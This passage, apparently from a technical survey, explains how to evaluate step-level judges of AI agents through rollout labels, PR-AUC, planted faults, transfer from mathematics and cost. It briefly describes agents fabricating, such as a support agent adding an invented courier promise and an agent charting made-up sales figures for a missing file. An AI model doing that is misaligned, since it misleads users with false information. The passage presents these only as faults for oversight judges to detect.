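The sample has to be large because few steps matter. Suppose that 2% of steps noticeably change the chance of success. A hundred trajectories of 40 steps then contain 80 such steps. If the judge finds half of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points. If 40 of the steps are in successful trajectories and 40 in failed ones, the margin within each group is about 15 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a judge that misunderstands a trajectory will get several of its steps wrong. To account for this, the developer can randomly resample whole trajectories with replacement several hundred times, recomputing the score each time to see how much it varies.

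With 50 rollouts per prefix, labelling those 100 trajectories would take the policy 4.1 million steps. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents in interactive environments, describes rollouts with the agent itself as too slow to be practical, because a 4B model needed three to six seconds per step. It instead uses an agent that acts at random, which is fast but may give estimates far from the real agent's chances of success.

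A developer can use less compute by keeping the real policy and sampling continuations from fewer prefixes. *TPPO* (2026) checks value estimates for written reasoning by sampling continuations only at a fixed set of positions in each response. For the coding agent, a developer might sample at the start and after steps 10, 20 and 30, which takes 5,000 steps instead of 41,000. The estimates would be close to 0.60, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, so the big drop must happen between steps 11 and 20, and the developer can sample more prefixes there. The developer can also check whether the judge's scores at the same four points show the drop.

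Human labels are enough to test a judge of progress. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judges of computer-use agents this way. For each step, the judge labels which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. The benchmark compares these answers with human labels by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

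### PR-AUC and the chance baseline

Accuracy is useless when only 2% of steps matter, because a judge that says no step matters is right 98% of the time. Two other quantities are more informative:

precision = flagged steps that matter / all flagged steps

recall = flagged steps that matter / all steps that matter

Precision and recall both depend on how many steps the judge flags. To avoid choosing a cutoff, the developer sorts the steps by score and calculates precision and recall at each position down the list. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the PR-AUC. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each step that matters.

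Suppose 4 of 200 steps matter, and two judges rank the steps differently. The table also gives AUROC, which here is the chance that a step that matters ranks above one that doesn't.

| Judge | Positions of the four steps | Precision at each | PR-AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 20, 100 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.15, 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| B | 10, 15, 20, 25 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

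Judge B has the better AUROC, but its top five steps contain none of the four positives, while judge A's contain two. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves, from which AUROC is computed, can mislead when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that PR-AUC is generally the better measure in such cases. Judge A is better for a person who can check five steps per trajectory, and judge B is better for one who can check 25 and must not miss any positives.

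According to *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020), the PR-AUC for random guessing equals the share of positives, so here it should be 0.02. But on a list of only 200 steps, random orders average about 0.04, so the safest baseline is the average PR-AUC over many shuffles of the judge's scores. PR-AUC is also imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare, according to *Resolving power* (2023).

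The PR-AUC baseline depends on the share of positives, so a developer should compare the scores for failed and successful trajectories with their respective baselines, not directly with each other. A score of 0.10 is five times chance if 2% of steps matter but only twice chance if 5% do.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect judge would not get a PR-AUC of 1.0, because rollout labels contain errors. A developer can estimate how much this matters by splitting the rollouts at each prefix into two halves, computing labels from one half and advantage estimates from the other, and scoring the estimates as if they came from a judge. If estimates from 25 rollouts per prefix in the second half reach a PR-AUC of only 0.6 against the labels, then a judge at 0.3 has reached half of that score.

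This ceiling is probably a little low, because the half of the rollouts used as the judge has sampling errors that a judge that output the true advantages would not have. Scoring that half against labels from all the rollouts gives a figure that is too high, because the half also contributes to the labels. Reporting both figures gives a range for the ceiling. With human labels, the agreement between two independent annotators can be used to estimate the ceiling.

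### Prompted and fine-tuned judges against measured advantage

In September 2026, Du and colleagues tested judges this way on mathematics. Three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and thinking switched off, each wrote ten answers to 180 problems from six benchmarks. The team cut every answer into steps at blank lines and ran 50 rollouts from each prefix.

One study counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of success by more than 0.1 in either direction. Comparing 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per prefix. The researchers therefore assumed that the value stays flat for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool rollouts across each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a jump of 0.1 at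 its edge. They kept a jump only if it was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could trace it to a single step.

The team checked these labels by repeating the labelling on half of the rollouts. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps reappeared in the other half, compared with 10% to 36% of steps flagged by comparing neighbouring prefixes one pair at a time. The method's main weakness is gradual change. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

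Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in the 1.7B model's answers to held-out problems from five of the benchmarks, and 2.3% on the sixth, the AMC 23 competition. With thinking on, the share was about 0.5%. These figures are somewhat too low, because the method misses about half of all jumps of 0.15 and a quarter of those of 0.2. It would find the coding agent's misreading at step 12 but would not count the useful search at step 7, whose advantage of +0.10 does not exceed the threshold.

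The prompted judges were four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with thinking on. Each saw the question, the correct answer, the whole response and the step to be judged, then rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The team also fine-tuned classifier judges from the same four models, using the rollout values as labels. They subtracted neighbouring predictions from these classifiers to get advantages. The table gives PR-AUC on the held-out problems.

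| Judge | Answers | PR-AUC | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | All | About 0.02 | |
| Best prompted judge (Qwen3.6-27B) | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Classifier judges | Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Classifier judges | Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best prompted judge scored about three times better than chance but only about a ninth of the ceiling, or a sixth on AMC 23. Fine-tuned judges reached about half the ceiling on incorrect answers but only 10–20% of it on correct ones. The 27B classifier did only about as well as the 1.7B one.

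The classifiers' most confident scores were much more reliable than their scores overall. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in incorrect answers, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. Among the top 2%, precision fell to about half the ceiling. In correct answers, only 8% to 16% of the top 0.5% were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%.

How the team asked for the score also mattered. When the prompted judges estimated the probability of reaching the final answer after each step, and the team subtracted neighbouring estimates, the results were no better than chance for every size of judge. When the team asked for the advantage directly, PR-AUC ranged from 0.021 with the smallest judge to 0.065 with Qwen3.6-27B. The prompt for step 12 shown earlier relies on the same subtraction, so it may do no better. The classifiers, by contrast, did better when they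 learned value than when they learned advantage.

### Spotting errors and estimating value

Du and colleagues suggest that the gap between correct and incorrect answers may arise because an obvious mistake is easier to recognise than the step that made a solution work. A judge trained to find errors learns what mistakes look like, which helps it with the coding agent's step 12, but it learns little about why the empty search at step 7 was useful. The reason may not appear in the text at all, because a step's value also depends on what the policy would have done without it.

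The gap may also be partly an artefact. In many incorrect answers, the consequential step is the one that states the final answer, because the model makes up a number instead of deriving it. A classifier can learn to flag steps that state a final answer without learning to recognise mistakes.

The definition of advantage matters too. In these results, a rollout counts as a success if it reaches the same final answer as the original response, even if that answer is wrong. Advantage defined this way is what a step-value judge should estimate when the original response is correct, but when the response is incorrect, it measures how far a step pushed the model towards that wrong answer.

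Du and colleagues repeated the test, counting a rollout as a success only if it reached the correct answer, and the judges did worse. The classifiers' PR-AUC was between 0.028 and 0.092, against a ceiling of 0.60. Most prompted judges were at chance on the held-out problems, and the exception, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.013 where chance was 0.005. Relative to chance, the classifiers did at least as well on correct answers as on incorrect ones. The judges were therefore weak under both definitions of success, but their advantage on incorrect answers appeared only under the first.

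The evidence covers only math problems, policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and Qwen judges with at most 32 billion. Du and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the test on the 8B policy and on the 1.7B policy with thinking on. Prompted judges improved with size, so a frontier model might do considerably better. The team didn't test the same judges at finding errors, so the contrast between the two skills comes from comparing different studies.

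### Planted faults and their clean originals

A third option, besides rollouts and human labels, is to plant an error in each of a set of successful runs, which gives the developer exact labels without extra labeling work. REFLECT rewrote a step and left later steps unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) also reran the tool calls after each edit, so every result the judge read came from the environment.

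The environment is a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A script that always follows the correct procedure produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs with one error each, 50 of each of six types. In one type, the agent looks up the order twice and never reads the refund policy. In another, it handles the request correctly but adds a made-up promise to its reply, such as that a courier will come tomorrow.

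Two of the judges use the same 14B model, Qwen2.5. One reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and the other reads every step and must check each against the procedure. For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of 50 faulty runs, which looks like a recall of 50%. But it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean runs they came from. The pairs divide as follows:

| | Clean original flagged | Clean original passed |
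|---|---|---|
| Faulty run flagged | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty run passed | 2 | 23 |

The 15 pairs in the top left tell us nothing, because the judge objected to the run before anyone planted the fault. Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty runs:

paired discrimination = 25/50 − 17/50 = 0.16

The judge that read every step flagged only 9 of the 50 faulty runs and none of the originals, for a paired discrimination of 0.18. The reply-only judge has almost three times the recall but is no better at telling faulty runs from the originals. The next table compares the judges on two types of fault, with 50 pairs of each. The 8B judge is Llama 3.1, which also read every step.

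| Fault | Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean originals flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 14B, reply only | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong tool | 14B, every step | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wrong tool | 8B, every step | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Invented promise | 14B, reply only | 25 | 17 | 0.16 |
| Invented promise | 14B, every step | 9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Invented promise | 8B, every step | 50 | 50 | 0 |

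The wrong-tool fault doesn't change the agent's reply, so the reply-only judge received identical input for both runs in a pair and could not have detected the fault. The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, almost regardless of their content, which gave it the highest recall of any judge in the study, 99%.

The comparison also shows changes that recall alone would hide. In October, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Its recall on faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from between 34% and 76%, depending on the type of fault, to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times. A change of serving software therefore also requires a retest, and every retest should include the clean originals.

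The instructions mattered as well as the input. When the 14B model read every step but had to judge only the reply, it flagged 6 of the 50 wrong-tool runs instead of all 50. Telling it to check each step didn't make it check the reply. It caught one of the four invented sentences, about a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A developer who plants faults should vary the wording of the faults, because otherwise one memorable phrase can account for most of the result.

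A small test with no false alarms is weak evidence that a judge is safe to rely on. The judge that read every step raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs are faulty, a judge with that rate would be correct on only 55% of the runs it flags.

Testing a value judge with planted faults takes care, because a fault doesn't always spoil the result. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer still gets the right refund or the right referral to a person. A correctness judge should flag these runs, but a value judge should barely lower its score, unless the developer counts a broken procedure or an invented promise as a failure. A developer can test the judge on both groups, checking that its score falls after faults that spoil the result and barely changes after the others.

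Mohammadi's figures come from one simulated environment and two small models. Real faults may also be harder to catch. When the 14B model itself acted as the agent in 60 runs, an automatic checker found 13 faulty runs, all with the agent stopping too early. The judge that read every step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted.

### Exact step or within one step

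Early stops also cause trouble for a judge that must say where a run went wrong. Mohammadi labelled the last step the agent carried out as the error. The judge caught 44 planted early stops, naming that step in 6 cases and the missing next step in 18. Both answers are sensible, but only the first counts as correct.

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, May 2026) found a much larger effect. Eight models read 400 short agent trajectories and gave the number of the first step that went wrong. The table shows four of the models.

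| Judge | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.2% | 91.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 8.9% | 76.9% |

The eight models' exact accuracy was 9% to 15%, but their accuracy within one step was 77% to 94%. Judges that couldn't find an error at all would not land next to it so often, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect a mismatch in conventions. Their labels number the steps from 0 and mark the agent's decision that caused the error. A judge that counts from 1, or that marks the later result where the error shows up, will be off by one almost every time. This is only a plausible explanation, because the prompt did ask for numbering from 0. A language model wrote all the trajectories and labels, and no person checked them.

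The same thing could happen with the coding agent, whose steps we number from 1. A judge could find the right mistake, the misreading at step 12, but report it as step 11 because it counts from 0, or as step 13 because it marks the first edit to the wrong file.

Accuracy within one step has a higher chance baseline, particularly on short trajectories. If the error is equally likely to be at any step, guessing gives these scores:

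| Steps in the trajectory | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 7% |

A judge's exact-match score may be low because it counts steps differently from the labels. To check, the developer can subtract the labelled step from the judge's step on each trajectory. If most of the differences are +1, or most are −1, the judge is probably using a different convention. Numbering every step in the prompt, defining what a step includes and adding one solved example should correct this. If the differences scatter in both directions, the judge has trouble locating the error.

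A person reviewing the coding agent's work loses little if the judge points to step 13 instead of step 12. If the judge supplies rewards, the same error would penalise the competent edit at step 13 and leave the misreading at step 12 unpunished, so a judge used for training has to find the exact step.

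## Moving a judge from mathematics to agent tasks

Most of the trained judges described so far learned from written mathematics, because that is what the available labels cover. A developer with a coding or web agent would rather reuse one of these judges than label thousands of agent steps. Reusing a judge works only if it learned to check work in general, not just to recognize mistakes in mathematics.

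### How an action differs from a line of mathematics

A judge can check a line of algebra by reading the lines above it. An agent's action is harder to check because part of the step is output from an environment the agent doesn't control. When the coding agent searches a module, no rule of inference determines whether the search is valid.

Mistakes in agent tasks also vary more in how much they reduce the chance of success. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that actions have no clear-cut correctness, and gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and returns with the back button. The click was a poor decision, but it barely changed the chance of success. If the same agent buys the wrong product, it may be unable to undo the purchase. Judges trained on PRM800K see no labels after the first mistake in a solution, so they get little practice at distinguishing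 mistakes that the policy will repair from those it won't.

Exploration can look like a mistake too. In another of their examples, an agent must log in before it can post a comment on a page, so it has to move away from the comment box to open the login page.

An agent can carry out every step competently and still fail the user. Under the annotation guide for *OSWorld-Pro*, creating a substitute for a missing file doesn't make the subgoal that needs it achievable, unless the substitute is a valid replacement, such as the same file from an appropriate source. Suppose a user asks for a chart of last quarter's sales and the spreadsheet is missing. An agent could invent plausible figures and chart them perfectly, and a judge that looks only for errors within the work would approve every step. Company rules cause the same difficulty in customer service, where a correctly calculated refund is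 still wrong if the policy forbids it.

### Physics questions and code

The shortest move away from mathematics is to other written problems. Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM only on mathematics, then tested it on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It beat a classifier judge trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points on the physics questions and 4.5 on the programming problems. Both judges started from the same base model, so a stronger base model can't explain the gap.

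These tests are still close to the training domain. A physics solution is largely mathematics, and a judge can trace a short program line by line. In both cases the judge reads self-contained text with a checkable result and no responses from an environment.

ThinkPRM barely helped when Oh and colleagues used it to choose among agents' attempts. This doesn't prove it can't judge actions, because its extreme scores make close attempts hard to rank and the trajectories were very different from the short solutions it was trained on.

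### GPRM: finding errors in agent trajectories

The most direct evidence for transfer comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge on mathematics and then had it locate errors in agent trajectories. For each step, the judge reads the task, the earlier steps with its own verdict on each, the step itself and all the steps that follow. Before giving its verdict, it writes out whether the step agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still serves the task.

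The training data came in two batches. For the first, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, inserted an error into the solution of each of 80,000 hard mathematics problems and wrote the four checks. If its verdict was wrong, it redid the analysis. Half of the inserted errors contradicted an earlier step, and the rest were invalid steps, departures from the goal, or steps that later work showed to be wrong. The second batch used 10,000 difficult solutions from PRM800K, chosen partly because their errors came late. The large model wrote the steps missing after each first error, and the researchers kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. This produced about 20,000 examples for GRPO, which rewarded each correct verdict.

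Judges with 4 and 14 billion parameters were trained, then tested on Agent Error Bench, where the judge must name the earliest critical error in an agent's trajectory. The trajectories come from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (online shopping) and GAIA. The baselines all use GPT-4.1.

| Judge | ALFWorld | WebShop | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one direct prompt | 28% | 30% | 26% | 28.0% |
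| GPT-4.1, binary search for the error | 20% | 14% | 22% | 18.7% |
| AgentDebug, a GPT-4.1 error-finding method | 35% | 42% | 58% | 45.0% |
| GPRM-4B | 38% | 44% | 60% | 47.0% |
| GPRM-14B | 46% | 51% | 67% | 54.0% |

The GPRM averages are as published, though the three environments average slightly higher, at 47.3% and 54.7%.

A 14B judge trained on no agent data located the error in more than half of the trajectories, 9 points ahead of the best GPT-4.1 method. It is unclear how much the mathematics training contributed, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a classifier on the same data or run the untrained Qwen3 models on these trajectories. The untrained 14B model might have done nearly as well with the same four checks and the same view of later steps. GPT-4.1 is also a fairly weak baseline in 2026, since it is an older model that does not reason at length before answering.

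Seeing later steps probably matters a lot. After the first stage of training, removing them lowered the 4B judge's F1 on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3, while removing its earlier verdicts lowered F1 to 61.1. A judge can legitimately use later steps to explain why a finished run failed. For example, a judge that is shown the coding agent's patch failing at step 40 can trace the failure back to the misreading at step 12.

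A judge that has to choose an agent's next action cannot see the steps that follow it. In guided search on mathematics, the researchers got around this by having the policy finish the whole solution from each candidate step before GPRM scored it, which increased token use by 72%. Doing the same with an agent would require a copy of the environment for each candidate, as rollouts do. The researchers left tests of GPRM inside a running agent to future work.

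GPRM was less impressive on general questions. On pairs of answers with checkable correctness, the 4B judge averaged 0.64 across mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. An 8B model that outputs only a score, but was trained on broader, general preference data, matched that average and did better on code (0.74 against 0.65).

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Training on agent data removes the need for transfer, but the labels are harder to get. Xi and colleagues trained their judge, AgentPRM, to score what they call promise and progress. Promise is step value and progress is advantage. AgentPRM is a classifier judge, and its training combines two errors. Apart from constant factors, the loss is

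loss = (error in the value)² + β × (error in the change since the last step)²

with β set to 1. The coding agent's chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.15 at step 12. Suppose one judge predicts 0.60 and then 0.05, and another predicts 0.60 and then 0.25. Both are off by 0.10 after step 12, so a loss on value alone treats them equally, at 0.01. But the first judge has the fall exactly right, while the second underestimates it by 0.20. The extra term raises the second judge's loss to 0.05.

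The labels need no rollouts from intermediate steps. Xi and colleagues sample 16 complete attempts at each task and label every step with a mixture of the final result and the judge's own current estimates for that step and the ones after it. This is temporal-difference learning, and they set the weights by a method called generalized advantage estimation. If the method doesn't otherwise discount later results, then

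weight on the final result = λ^(steps remaining)

With λ at 0.95, a step with five steps remaining takes 77% of its label from the real result. The coding agent's step 12 has 28 steps remaining and would take only 24%, so the judge would learn mostly from its own estimates. The method suits the experiments' tasks, which last at most 6 or 20 steps, but it might work less well on long ones. Its practical advantage is that the developer never has to save a copy of the environment mid-run, only reset it, because every attempt starts from the beginning.

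Xi and colleagues compared this with the hard rollout labels of *Math-Shepherd*. Rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions. Judges trained on the rollout labels also guided search slightly worse. Some of that gap probably comes from using hard labels with as many as 16 rollouts per step.

The table shows scores for a 3B agent using beam search, which kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. TextCraft is a game about crafting items from ingredients.

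| Judge guiding the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, agent fine-tuned on expert runs | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Trained on final results only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Trained on value only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM led by 19 points on WebShop and 12 on TextCraft, with about 100 test tasks in each, but its lead on BabyAI was too small to support a conclusion. Removing the progress term made the judge worse, so the gain does not come only from the labelling method. These results don't measure transfer, because the researchers trained and tested the judge in the same three environments. The method also worked on grade-school mathematics, but with a judge trained on mathematics.

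### AgentRM: from three agent tasks to nine

The similarly named *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does test transfer, between agent tasks. It trained an 8B classifier judge on WebShop, Alfworld and Sciworld (a set of simulated science experiments). The step values came from a tree search in which an 8B agent tried several actions at each point and played them out to the end. The judge then chose among five attempts at each of nine tasks, six of which it had never seen. An 8B model with no fine-tuning on these tasks made the attempts.

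The control was an untrained model of the same size, prompted to choose among the five attempts. The "no judge" column gives the result of a single attempt in which the agent always picks the most likely next token. Scores measure success or partial progress out of 100.

| Task | Seen in training | No judge | Untrained 8B judge | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
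| Alfworld | Yes | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| Sciworld | Yes | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI | No | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | No | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| Pddl (planning puzzles) | No | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up data) | No | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (editing lists and sheets) | No | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Average, weighted by number of tasks | | 52.7 | 52.1 | 61.5 |

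AgentRM improved results on five of the six unseen tasks. The largest gains were on BabyAI, which resembles two of the training tasks, and on Maze. Every Maze score is a multiple of four, so the test set probably has 25 mazes and the gain is probably seven of them. On Pddl, choosing with AgentRM was worse than using no judge.

On average, the untrained judge did slightly worse than taking the agent's most likely attempt, although it helped on five tasks and did a little better than AgentRM on ToolQuery. Most of the loss came from Sciworld. The comparison is a bit unfair to both judges, because they chose among five randomly sampled attempts, which can be worse than the most likely one. A random pick from those five would have been a better baseline. The result is from early 2025 and applies to a small model without long deliberation, so a stronger prompted judge might still do better.

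AgentRM also raised average scores for agents other than the one that produced its training data, from 62.4 to 74.9 for Llama-3-70B and from 52.1 to 59.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. However, Qwen2.5-14B's score on ToolQuery fell from 80.0 to 48.3. Some loss is expected when the agent changes, because a step's value depends on the policy, but a developer who looked only at the average would miss this drop.

Xia and colleagues also tested the reverse transfer, using AgentRM to choose among five answers to mathematics and coding problems. Accuracy went from 81.1% to 79.1% on grade-school problems, from 48.4% to 49.2% on competition problems and from 13.3% to 13.9% on code. They take the small changes as a sign that the judge learned general reasoning. A more natural reading is that it couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones, since choosing among five should otherwise have improved accuracy more.

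### Agreement with people on computer use

Even strong prompted judges have trouble with the parts of agent work that mathematics lacks. *OSWorld-Pro* has one agent run for each of 305 tasks on Linux desktops. The runs average 55 steps, with four human labels per step. A second person labelled each run independently, giving a human score for comparison. The table shows macro-F1 for the best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, which read each whole run with its screenshots in one call.

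| What the judge must decide about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6-Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it targets | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 67.8 | 94.3 |

The judge could recognise finished work almost as well as a person. It was much worse at deciding whether the agent could still succeed and whether a step had helped, which are the questions closest to step value and advantage. Its feasibility score of 61.9 is not much better than the score of about 46 it would get by calling every subgoal feasible.

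More reasoning made the feasibility judgments worse. People marked the subgoal as infeasible on 15.3% of steps, while the judge marked it infeasible on 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% with the most reasoning. Perhaps a model that thinks for longer finds more ways the agent might still succeed. A strong judge runs the same risk when it rates the coding agent's chances by its own ability to fix the bug.

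The researchers suspect that the labels for feasibility and progress are more subjective. An option may seem missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and a code edit that adds a feature but introduces a bug may or may not count as progress. But two people agreed closely on both questions, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap. The progress score may also overstate the judge's ability, because the benchmark scores progress only on steps where the judge got the subgoal and its feasibility right.

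Progress labels can also differ from advantage because they follow their own conventions. Under the guide, checking something usually counts as progress only if it changes what the agent should do next. So annotators could reasonably mark the coding agent's empty search at step 7 as no progress, even though it raised the chance of success by 0.10.

The judges tested are prompted frontier models, and nobody has reported results from a judge trained on these labels. The tests cover only OpenAI's models because the other models returned errors on requests with hundreds of screenshots.

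### Does writing help a judge transfer?

ThinkPRM, a generative judge, did better than a classifier on science and code in the only comparison outside mathematics where both started from the same model. This may be because a generative judge can write out its reasoning about a new problem using all of its base model's knowledge, while a classifier has to turn what it learned about mathematics into a score in one pass.

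Another possible explanation is the amount of training. The classifier saw about ninety times as many mathematics labels as ThinkPRM and may have lost more of what the base model knew about other subjects. The version of ThinkPRM trained on 65,000 critiques also did somewhat worse outside mathematics, so writing critiques didn't prevent the decline.

The agent results don't separate the effects of writing out reasoning, the base model and the amount of training. GPRM writes out its reasoning and located errors well, but it wasn't compared with a classifier or with an untrained version of the same model. ThinkPRM also writes out its reasoning, but it was almost useless for choosing among agent attempts. AgentRM, which writes out no reasoning, carried over to most of the unseen agent tasks, presumably because it had been trained on other agent tasks.

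Comparing four judges built from one base model would separate the effects of mathematics training, writing critiques and the amount of training. One would be the base model, prompted without training. Two would be fine-tuned on the same small set of mathematics labels, one with critiques and one without. The fourth would be a classifier trained on a large set. All four would score the same agent steps without seeing later steps. If the untrained model matched the version with critiques, the mathematics training would add nothing. If the two versions fine-tuned on the small set tied and both beat the classifier, the amount of training would matter more than writing critiques.

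A developer can run the first of these comparisons on a few hundred labelled steps before adopting a mathematics-trained judge. If the judge fails, even a modest amount of agent data may be more useful. With only 4,000 labelled states, AgentRM reached an average of 57.6, which gave it more than half of its full gain over using no judge.

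## Judging long trajectories at an affordable cost

Agent trajectories are usually much longer than written solutions to mathematics problems, and a judge that scores every step has to reread the earlier steps each time. This can make a judge too expensive to use even if it is otherwise good enough.

### The bill for 100 steps

For a trajectory of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens each, the earlier formulas give 5.05 million input tokens in total for one call per step and 100,000 for a single call at the end. These counts exclude the task and the instructions.

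API providers reduce this cost through caching. They store the part of a prompt they have already processed and charge less, often a tenth of the input price, when the next call starts with the same text. Of the 5.05 million tokens, 4.95 million are repeats, so the bill falls to the equivalent of

100,000 + 4,950,000 / 10 = 595,000 tokens

OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 1.25 times the input price for storing new text, which raises the figure to 620,000.

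The next table adds output tokens, assuming 100 per step for a short critique and 2,000 for a long one. It uses OpenAI's list prices as of October 2026. The small judge is GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The large judge is GPT-6 Astra, which costs 100 times as much.

| How the judge reads the trajectory | Small judge, short critiques | Small judge, long critiques | Large judge, short critiques | Large judge, long critiques |
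|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step, no caching | $0.51 | $0.61 | $51.00 | $60.50 |
| One call per step, caching | $0.07 | $0.16 | $6.70 | $16.20 |
| One call at the end | $0.02 | $0.11 | $1.50 | $11.00 |

With short critiques, caching cuts the large judge's bill by 87%. With long critiques, the bill after caching is $16.20, of which $10 is for output, which caching doesn't affect. Scoring 10,000 trajectories for training, with caching and short critiques, would cost $67,000 with the large judge and $670 with the small one. OpenAI doubles the input price for long prompts, and these figures assume that a prompt of 100,000 tokens counts as short.

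### Caching and batching

Caching doesn't change what the judge reads, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the developer has to write the prompt with caching in mind. In the earlier prompt for step 12, the newest step has its own heading and moves into the history on the next call, so the text shared by two successive calls ends at step 11. As a result, the developer pays full price for almost every step twice. It is cheaper to list all the steps in one format and put the question after the last one.

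Stored text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price, or for an hour at twice the input price. If the coding agent runs a ten-minute test suite between two steps, the five-minute cache expires before the next call.

The discount varies by model. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for most of its models but a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. That model has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Astra, but the input for the 100 cached calls would cost $2.49 instead of $6.20.

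Batching means submitting many requests at once and accepting slower replies. Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests, and this discount stacks with the caching discount. The two may not combine fully, because calls that run at the same time can't reuse text that none of them has stored yet. Batching works for judging finished trajectories, but not when an agent is waiting to act.

### Reading less of the history

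The developer can also call the judge after every ten steps and ask for ten scores, a compromise between one call per step and one call at the end. This takes 550,000 input tokens without caching, or the equivalent of 170,000 with it. The judge then sees up to nine later steps when it scores a step, and an agent that goes wrong at step 12 gets no warning until step 20. Accuracy may also fall, since the judges in REFLECT found many more planted errors when they saw one step at a time.

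Showing the judge only the last three steps takes 297,000 tokens. Caching saves little here because the text starts at a different step in every call. At a tenfold caching discount, the full history costs about twice as much as the three-step window. At Fable 5.1's discount, the full history costs the equivalent of about 249,000 tokens, so the three-step window would be more expensive. A short window also hides early mistakes. At step 30 of the coding example, the judge would see three competent edits and no sign of the misread error trace.

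Summaries keep some of that evidence. If they cut every earlier step to a tenth of its length, the judge reads 595,000 tokens. The tenfold caching discount gives the same saving without discarding anything, so summaries make most sense when caching is unavailable or the history no longer fits in the judge's context window.

A judge can also select which parts of a trajectory to read. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage judge for agents that operate desktop software, where every step has a screenshot. The judge first reads the agent's reasoning and actions as text and picks the few steps most likely to contain evidence for each success criterion. It then scores the criteria from those steps' screenshots and can request more.

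On 120 finished tasks, this judge agreed with human annotators about success on 95, while a program that inspected the application's state agreed on 113. The judge missed mistakes that are tiny on screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. It also struggled when the evidence had scrolled out of a terminal window. Wei and colleagues didn't compare it with a judge that reads every screenshot, so selective reading may not have caused the errors. The program agreed with the annotators on only about 85% of tasks before an automatic repair process, in which a language model's verdicts helped to expose faulty checks.

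### Judging only selected steps

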